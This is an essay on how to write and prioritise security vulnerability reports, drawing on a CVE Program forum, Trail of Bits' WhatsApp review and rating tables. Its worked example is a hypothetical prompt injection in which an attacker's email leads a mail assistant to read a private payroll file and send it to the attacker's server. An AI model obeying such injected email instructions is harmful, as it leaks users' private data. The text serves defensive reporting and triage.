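Participants said that AI-written reports now often look professional even when they are wrong, so good presentation is no longer a sign of a good report. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described reports that cite files and functions the project doesn't contain. Ayala's team is developing a tool called MINT to catch such errors before a maintainer spends time on the report.

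Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that models may rate severity better when they judge each CVSS metric against its definition than when they go straight to a score. *Narratives Mislead* offers little support for this. When GPT-4o was asked to assess each metric before scoring, its accuracy rose only from 48.75% to 49.58%, and GPT-3.5-turbo did slightly worse. But Feng and colleagues didn't include the CVSS rules in their prompts, so they didn't quite test what Galinkin proposed.

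Several speakers wanted finders to help with the fix. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation asked for a proof of concept, tests and, where possible, a proposed patch. Many open-source maintainers have little time or money, and a patch can save them days of work. A large company may not need one. Microsoft's red team, for example, only identifies risks, and Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that product teams have the resources to develop fixes.

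A proposed patch can also be wrong. Ken Williams of Broadcom warned that AI tools can find a real flaw and still recommend a weak fix. The finder should therefore describe the effect the patch is meant to prevent, so that the maintainer can look for a better fix.

The CVE Program has made some of these requests mandatory in its six-month pilot for AI companies. The companies must provide:

- evidence that someone else can reproduce, which a person has validated
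- the type of weakness from the CWE catalogue
- a link to the product's repository or download, and the affected versions
- a proposed fix or other remedy where feasible, unless the maintainer has said that it doesn't want one
- answers to reasonable questions about other fixes, such as whether the maintainer could block a much broader class of bad input

The last requirement could help prevent narrow patches like the one OpenAI made for ShadowLeak. The CVE Program also recommends recording the conditions an attack depends on, including configuration and login requirements, and asking whether the vulnerable set-up is likely in practice.

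Some of this does not apply to a hosted AI product. The mail assistant may have no public repository, download or version number, but the finders can still give dates, settings and logs.

The effort put into a report should also be proportionate to the fix. Chris Nims of Capital One told the forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. If the fix takes ten minutes and affects nobody, a short report with one clear test is enough. The mail assistant needs a fuller report because the fix would change a feature that customers use.

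### How security companies show severity and difficulty

Trail of Bits gives each finding two ratings. Hess and colleagues define them roughly as follows:

| Level | Severity | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The risk is small, or the client hasn't said it is important | The flaw is well known, and an attacker can use public tools or write a simple script |
| Medium | User information is at risk, and an attack could cause reputational, legal or moderate financial harm | The attacker must write an exploit or know the system in depth |
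| High | The flaw could affect many users and have serious reputational, legal or financial consequences | The attacker needs privileged access, and may need complex technical details or other weaknesses |

Trail of Bits rates findings that pose no immediate risk as "informational". Its severity ratings are broader than those in CVSS because they also reflect money, reputation and the client's priorities. A High from Trail of Bits therefore can't be compared directly with a High from CVSS.

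Rating severity and difficulty of exploitation separately helps a client decide what to fix first. Of the eight High-severity findings in the WhatsApp review, two were rated High for difficulty and six Medium. All else being equal, the six deserve attention first. A single combined score would hide the difference between a serious flaw that is hard to exploit and a modest one that is easy to exploit.

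The mail assistant attack would probably rate High for severity because it could affect many users. Its difficulty would be Medium while only the finders have the email, and Low once anyone can copy it. The difficulty scale covers skill and access but not reliability, so the report has to give the 30% success rate separately.

Each finding in the WhatsApp review starts with its ratings, type, target and repair status. A description comes next, often with an "exploit scenario" (a brief story about an attacker), followed by short-term and long-term recommendations. In one scenario, a Meta engineer builds a device that imitates a secure graphics processor and records users' data before passing it on. An executive could follow that story without understanding the code.

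NCC Group (2025) reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries too. Its 76-page report also opens with an executive summary and puts a table of findings before the details, so readers can stop once they have what they need.

Hess and colleagues also list what they didn't test, such as physical tampering with the servers. Without a list like this, an executive may assume a danger doesn't exist because the report doesn't mention it.

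### What an executive needs to decide

An executive first needs to know what could happen and to whom. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains this well by warning that vulnerabilities could expose millions of users' private messages. The executive summary of the original review is more precise but harder to read, because it uses the names of hardware features and internal protocols. A busy reader may also see only the number of findings, which Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) gives as 28 issues: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. Those counts don't show what anyone could have lost, or whether Meta has fixed the problems.

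A second table in the review adds the state of the repairs:

| State of the repair | High | Medium | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly finished | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Not made | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

This is much more useful, but the executive still needs a sentence on each of the two High findings that Meta only partly resolved. One is that outsiders can't fully check the software by rebuilding it from source code. The other is that users' phones can't fully verify that the processors handling their messages are in Meta's custody.

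The mail assistant's 30% is the chance that a single attack email works, but an executive might read it as the chance that a customer will lose a file. The chance of losing a file also depends on how many people will try the attack, which nobody knows. The writer can still say that an attack would require few resources and would probably succeed within a few emails, and that there are no known victims.

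The executive also needs to know what decision to make and by when. Participants at the CVE Program's forum said leaders often hear about AI and vulnerabilities through hype or second-hand accounts, which puts pressure on security teams without always leading to better decisions. A report that describes a danger without requesting a decision could have the same effect.

The report should give the downsides of each option. The WhatsApp review gives none for its recommendations, perhaps because outside testers can't easily estimate them. The client can add them, as Meta did in one of its replies. Meta had kept a version of OpenSSL, an encryption library, that had a known low-severity flaw. It explained that the latest version made the system much slower and that it knew of no concrete and relevant way to exploit the flaw. With both reasons stated, a reader who disagrees with the choice can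 challenge a specific one.

The report should state what risk would remain after the recommended repair. An executive who thinks a quick fix has solved the whole problem has little reason to pay for a redesign.

### The mail assistant, written up twice

This is how the finders might describe the attack to engineers. The version numbers are invented, like the product.

> **An outsider can read a user's private files through the assistant's web fetch.** Anyone who can email the user can cross the boundary between email sender and the user's files. We tested assistant 4.1, model build 0912, on default settings with one test inbox. The assistant can open files and fetch addresses without approval. We sent the attached email unedited, confirmed that it reached the inbox, and then, as the user, asked for an inbox summary. The assistant read the email, the tool log showed that it opened a dummy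 payroll file, and the attacker's server received the file's contents. This happened in 12 of 40 trials (30%, or about 97% within ten emails), and the logs are attached. We have not shown theft of several files, and we know of no attacks on customers. The root cause is that the assistant fetches addresses the user didn't supply (CWE-1426). We propose that it fetch only addresses the user typed, which means users would have to copy links from emails. Until then, administrators can turn off web access. The retest should request forbidden addresses directly, and the code must refuse them all. It should then run the email 300 times, and the server should receive nothing. After the fix, emails could still distort summaries, and a new tool could reopen the leak. A redesign that separates planning from reading would address the risk from new tools.

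The maker's triage team could then write this for the executive:

> We need a decision this week on whether to restrict the mail assistant's web access. Anyone who can email a customer could steal a private file, such as a payroll file, if the customer asks the assistant for an inbox summary. The attack worked in 12 of 40 tests on a dummy file, and at that rate at least one of ten emails would almost always succeed. We know of no attacks on customers. We recommend letting the assistant open only web addresses the user typed, which would take a week to build and would require users to copy links from emails. We could instead turn off web access today, which would take the feature away from customers, or wait six months for the redesign, which would leave them exposed. After the recommended change, emails could still distort summaries, and a new tool could reopen the leak. The redesign would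 address the second problem.

The executive's version adds only the time estimates, which have to come from the product team. It leaves out the settings, the logs and the type of weakness, because none of them would change the decision. The attack email should go only to the engineers who need it, since anyone else who obtained it could use it. If further trials change the success rate, the team has to correct both documents.
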